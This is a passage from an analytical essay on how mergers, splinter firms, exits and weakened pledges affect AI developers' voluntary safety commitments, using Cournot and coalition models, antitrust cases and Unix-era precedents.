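The merged firm cuts its output to raise the price. The merger would be profitable if firm 3 kept its output the same, but the higher price makes it profitable for firm 3 to expand, which takes away more than the merged firm gained. The merger lowers the merging firms' joint profit by 11% and raises firm 3's profit by 78%.

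Merging all three firms raises their total profit from 0.1875 to 0.25, because no rival is left to expand its output. Salant and colleagues show that a merger lowers the merging firms' combined profit unless it includes at least 80% of the firms in the industry. In an industry of five, four firms would have to merge just to break even.

The model assumes identical products and no savings from combining operations. Frontier developers could save a great deal by merging, since two companies pay for two sets of training runs. With three firms, a merger of two would be profitable if it saved more than 0.0139, about a ninth of what the pair earned before fixed costs such as training runs. Salant and colleagues accept that savings can, but need not, be large enough to make a merger worthwhile.

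If executives understand this, we should expect fewer mergers between direct rivals than between companies in different businesses. The record in AI loosely fits that prediction. No two of the six companies on the Forum's 2025 list had merged. The large deals of 2026 joined a rocket company with an AI developer, and a chipmaker with a website that hosts models. But antitrust law also discourages mergers between leading rivals, so the pattern doesn't show that Cournot's model is the reason.

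### Promises after a merger

A company's obligations after an acquisition depend on how the buyer structures the deal. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, the company that survives a merger takes on the other's duties. A company that becomes a subsidiary keeps its own contracts. A buyer that hires the staff and licenses the technology usually does not take on the seller's obligations. In all these cases, voluntary safety promises are weaker than contracts because usually nobody can sue to enforce them.

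A company can lose most of the people who would carry out its safety promises and still be a signatory. Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, was one of the seven companies that made the first White House commitments in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Inflection continued under a new chief executive, and in May 2024 it signed the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. METR's 2025 list of published frameworks included Microsoft's but none from Inflection.

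Little was lost in this case, because Microsoft had made the same commitments and Inflection soon stopped competing to build the most advanced models. But the list of signatories still included both companies, although only one was still developing frontier models. If a developer that had signed nothing had hired the same people, they could have continued their work without any of Inflection's commitments applying to it. In September 2024, Britain's competition regulator decided that the hiring amounted to a merger and cleared it. A deal can therefore count as a merger under competition law without transferring any of the seller's voluntary commitments to the buyer.

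SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Three months later, xAI signed its testing agreement with the US government under its own name, and in September Elon Musk signed the White House accord on xAI's behalf. By December, SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list of companies meeting officials about the accord. xAI's commitment to the accord seems to have passed to SpaceX, helped by Musk running both companies.

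The meaning of the promise may still have changed. The accord requires a board committee to review AI safety, and SpaceX's directors must also oversee rockets and satellites. A larger company can pay for better controls and has more to lose in court after an accident, but a diversified company has less reason to protect the AI industry's shared reputation.

A merger can also turn a business partner into a rival. Cursor sells a programming tool that gives its users access to models from several developers. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI said on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor's product was much the same as before, but supplying it now meant supplying a direct competitor. A measurement of the two companies' relationship made in June would have been out of date by September.

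Unix had a similar episode. In 1988, several of Sun's competitors formed the Open Software Foundation, one of the two rival alliances described earlier, in response to AT&T's announcement of a large investment in Sun. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, report that Sun's competitors, many of which licensed Unix from AT&T, feared the deal would put them at a disadvantage.

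Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could have the opposite effect and bring Nvidia into the AI Alliance, which it had stayed out of. The Next Web reported that Nvidia confirmed the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September 2026 and promised to keep Hugging Face's site open. Hugging Face was a founding member of the alliance. If it keeps its seat, AMD and Intel will belong to the same body as a subsidiary of a larger rival whose absence may have made it easier for them to join.

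The rivalry formula from the previous section predicts that AMD will then become less committed to the Alliance. If AMD stays and contributes as before, the formula probably overstated how much AMD minds Nvidia's presence, or Hugging Face may have kept enough independence for its owner not to matter. Nvidia has also signed the White House accord, whose controls concern a company's own models. Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, so the purchase doesn't necessarily extend Nvidia's commitments to them.

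Joint bodies can also merge. In March 1993 the members of the two Unix alliances started a common project, and the alliances later combined into what became The Open Group. A member that had hedged by joining both would have ended up with a single membership. AT&T, whose technology had been at the centre of the dispute, sold its rights to Novell. Simcoe and Watson attribute the truce partly to slower market growth and to threats from Windows and Linux. Only Digital had ever produced a complete version of the Open Software Foundation's system.

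### When a team leaves to start a rival

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. He later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. OpenAI's public promises, including its 2018 charter, did not bind the people who left.

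In the five-firm example, a split that creates a sixth equal firm doesn't enlarge the stable coalition. Three members are still enough to make the effort worthwhile, so the newcomer can stay out and get a payoff of 3. The coalition's share of the industry falls from three-fifths to half. This suggests that a splinter company will free ride on the safety work of the company it left.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, made the White House commitments and co-founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. That September it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published its own framework in December. The split may have led to more safety promises than a single company would have made, because each company had a rival to compare itself with. It also added a competitor, and we can't observe how fast OpenAI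 would have moved without Anthropic.

People who quit because they want stricter safety rules are probably more likely to start a company that promises them than people who quit over pay. Their new company then has reason to distinguish itself, as the signalling account predicts. But one company's history can't show how splits usually turn out. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which was not among the Forum's six members in 2025. It hadn't released a model by then, so it may not have qualified for membership.

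### Exits and weakened promises

Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 as its first Chinese member and did not renew its membership for 2020. Wired reported that it left because of the membership cost and financial pressure, though relations between the United States and China were also worsening at the time. Baidu raised no objection on principle, unlike the governments that refused to sign the Paris declaration, and said it shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing a return.

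Both explanations are plausible and consistent with the theory of stable coalitions. The Partnership had about a hundred members and would carry on without Baidu, so Baidu had no reason to pay once the fee exceeded what it got from membership. A company that left only to save money should return when its finances improve, but political tension should keep a company away until relations improve.

The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership later in 2020 and was more open about why. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed how its corporate members behaved, and that the role for groups like itself was shrinking. This exit differs from the one in the model, where a member leaves to free ride on an effort that others continue, because Access Now doubted that there was much of an effort to benefit from.

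A company can also keep its memberships but weaken its promises. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. A version that took effect on 24 February dropped that commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's stated reasons were that the evidence of danger had remained too ambiguous to persuade others to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no single company could meet the strictest safeguards without the rest of the industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were racing ahead.

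This argument matches the five-firm example, in which a firm that makes the effort alone gives up 2.5 and gets back 1. It also fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm should hold back only if it expects its rival to do so. But Anthropic already knew in 2023 that its rivals had made no such promise. It may have hoped they would follow, and concluded after two and a half years that they wouldn't. Or the promise may have been easy to make while a pause seemed remote, and harder to keep as the models improved.

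The two accounts predict different behaviour if rivals become willing to pause. A company that gave up its pledge because nobody matched it should accept a binding joint version. Amodei's call seven months later for coordinated pacing is consistent with that, but no such agreement existed yet, so the call required little of Anthropic.

The change was also in tension with Anthropic's Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its own threshold. Anthropic could argue that it still complies, and the Seoul commitments set up no body to decide whether it does. The Forum kept Anthropic as a member. The Forum's entry conditions require that a safety review be able to delay a release, and the new policy still allows this.

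OpenAI had added its own escape clause in April 2025. Its framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

Such conditions can strengthen cooperation or undermine it. In the coalition of three, each member stays because its exit would end everyone's effort, so a clear rule that one breach releases the others gives each a reason to comply. The threat of racing works the same way in the model of pacing. But the rule has to depend on something the other members can observe. If each company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, a company that wants to relax its own can probably find a rival to use as justification.

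### A promise to help the winner

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI, and to assist it instead. This is an unusual promise for a leading developer. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

The clause is meant to address a problem at the end of a race, when the leader might skip safety work because a rival is close behind. Suppose AGI is worth 10, and the leading project has a 60% chance of building it first while OpenAI has a 40% chance. Racing carries a 20% chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing, so it is worth 4.8 to the leader and 3.2 to OpenAI. If stopping the race removes that danger, they can divide the full 10, and both are better off under any deal that gives the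 leader more than 4.8 and OpenAI more than 3.2.

Without such a deal, OpenAI would give up 3.2 and gain only a safer world. Its investors might resist that, so much would depend on the case-by-case agreements. Those agreements would also have to settle what OpenAI hands over (computing power, staff or its own models) and what happens to its other products.

Felstead points out that nobody can say in advance when the promise applies. The charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or "close to AGI", and it says only that the condition it gives "might" be typical. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualifies, so it could always conclude that the rival wasn't careful enough. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause.

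The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, though not under the charter. After dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, Reuters reported. Amodei declined. The merger would have reunited OpenAI with many of the people who had left it three years earlier. It would also have ended competition between two of the Forum's founders four months after they promised to cooperate.

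### Merger in place of agreement

Under American antitrust law, rivals that want to slow down together have an odd reason to consider merging. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, which need at least two parties. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because they share the same interests. A developer that wholly owned another could therefore pause work at both without breaking section 1.

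A single owner could also see both companies' internal models, so neither company could race in secret, and neither would have to guess whether the other would keep its word. Mistrust can lead two rivals to race even when both would profit more from pacing, whereas a single owner would choose pacing in that case because it is more profitable.

Full ownership matters under the Copperweld rule, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring, would not clearly make the two a single company. Creating a joint company does not guarantee protection either. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that American football teams could still conspire through the company they had set up to license their trademarks, because each team remained an independent business. SAFA, the planned standards body, would be in a similar position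 if its founders used it to agree on a pause.

The merger must also be legal. Felstead lists section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans anticompetitive mergers, as a separate part of antitrust law. Regulators would have good reason to apply this ban, since a merger ends competition over prices and products as well as over speed. A merger is hard to undo, unlike a pause agreement that could end after six months. Merging is also a poor guarantee of caution, because the merged company's management can abandon a pause on its own, whereas two companies that have signed a contract must both agree to change it.

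If two AI developers merged and paused development, a third could use the pause to catch up, just as an outside firm in Cournot's model expands when a merged firm cuts back. Only a merger of every frontier developer would remove that risk, but it would leave customers with one supplier and the public with no competing laboratory to notice its mistakes.

Regulators can, however, use a merger to obtain promises that companies would not otherwise make. AOL ran the largest American instant-messaging service in the 1990s and blocked rivals that tried to connect to it. Simcoe and Watson report that when the Federal Communications Commission approved AOL's merger with Time Warner in 2001, it required AOL to give rivals access to its directory of users before offering advanced services such as video messaging. A government could similarly make its approval of an AI merger depend on outside testing,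 or on the buyer taking over every safety commitment the seller had made. Those conditions would be enforceable, unlike the seller's original commitments.
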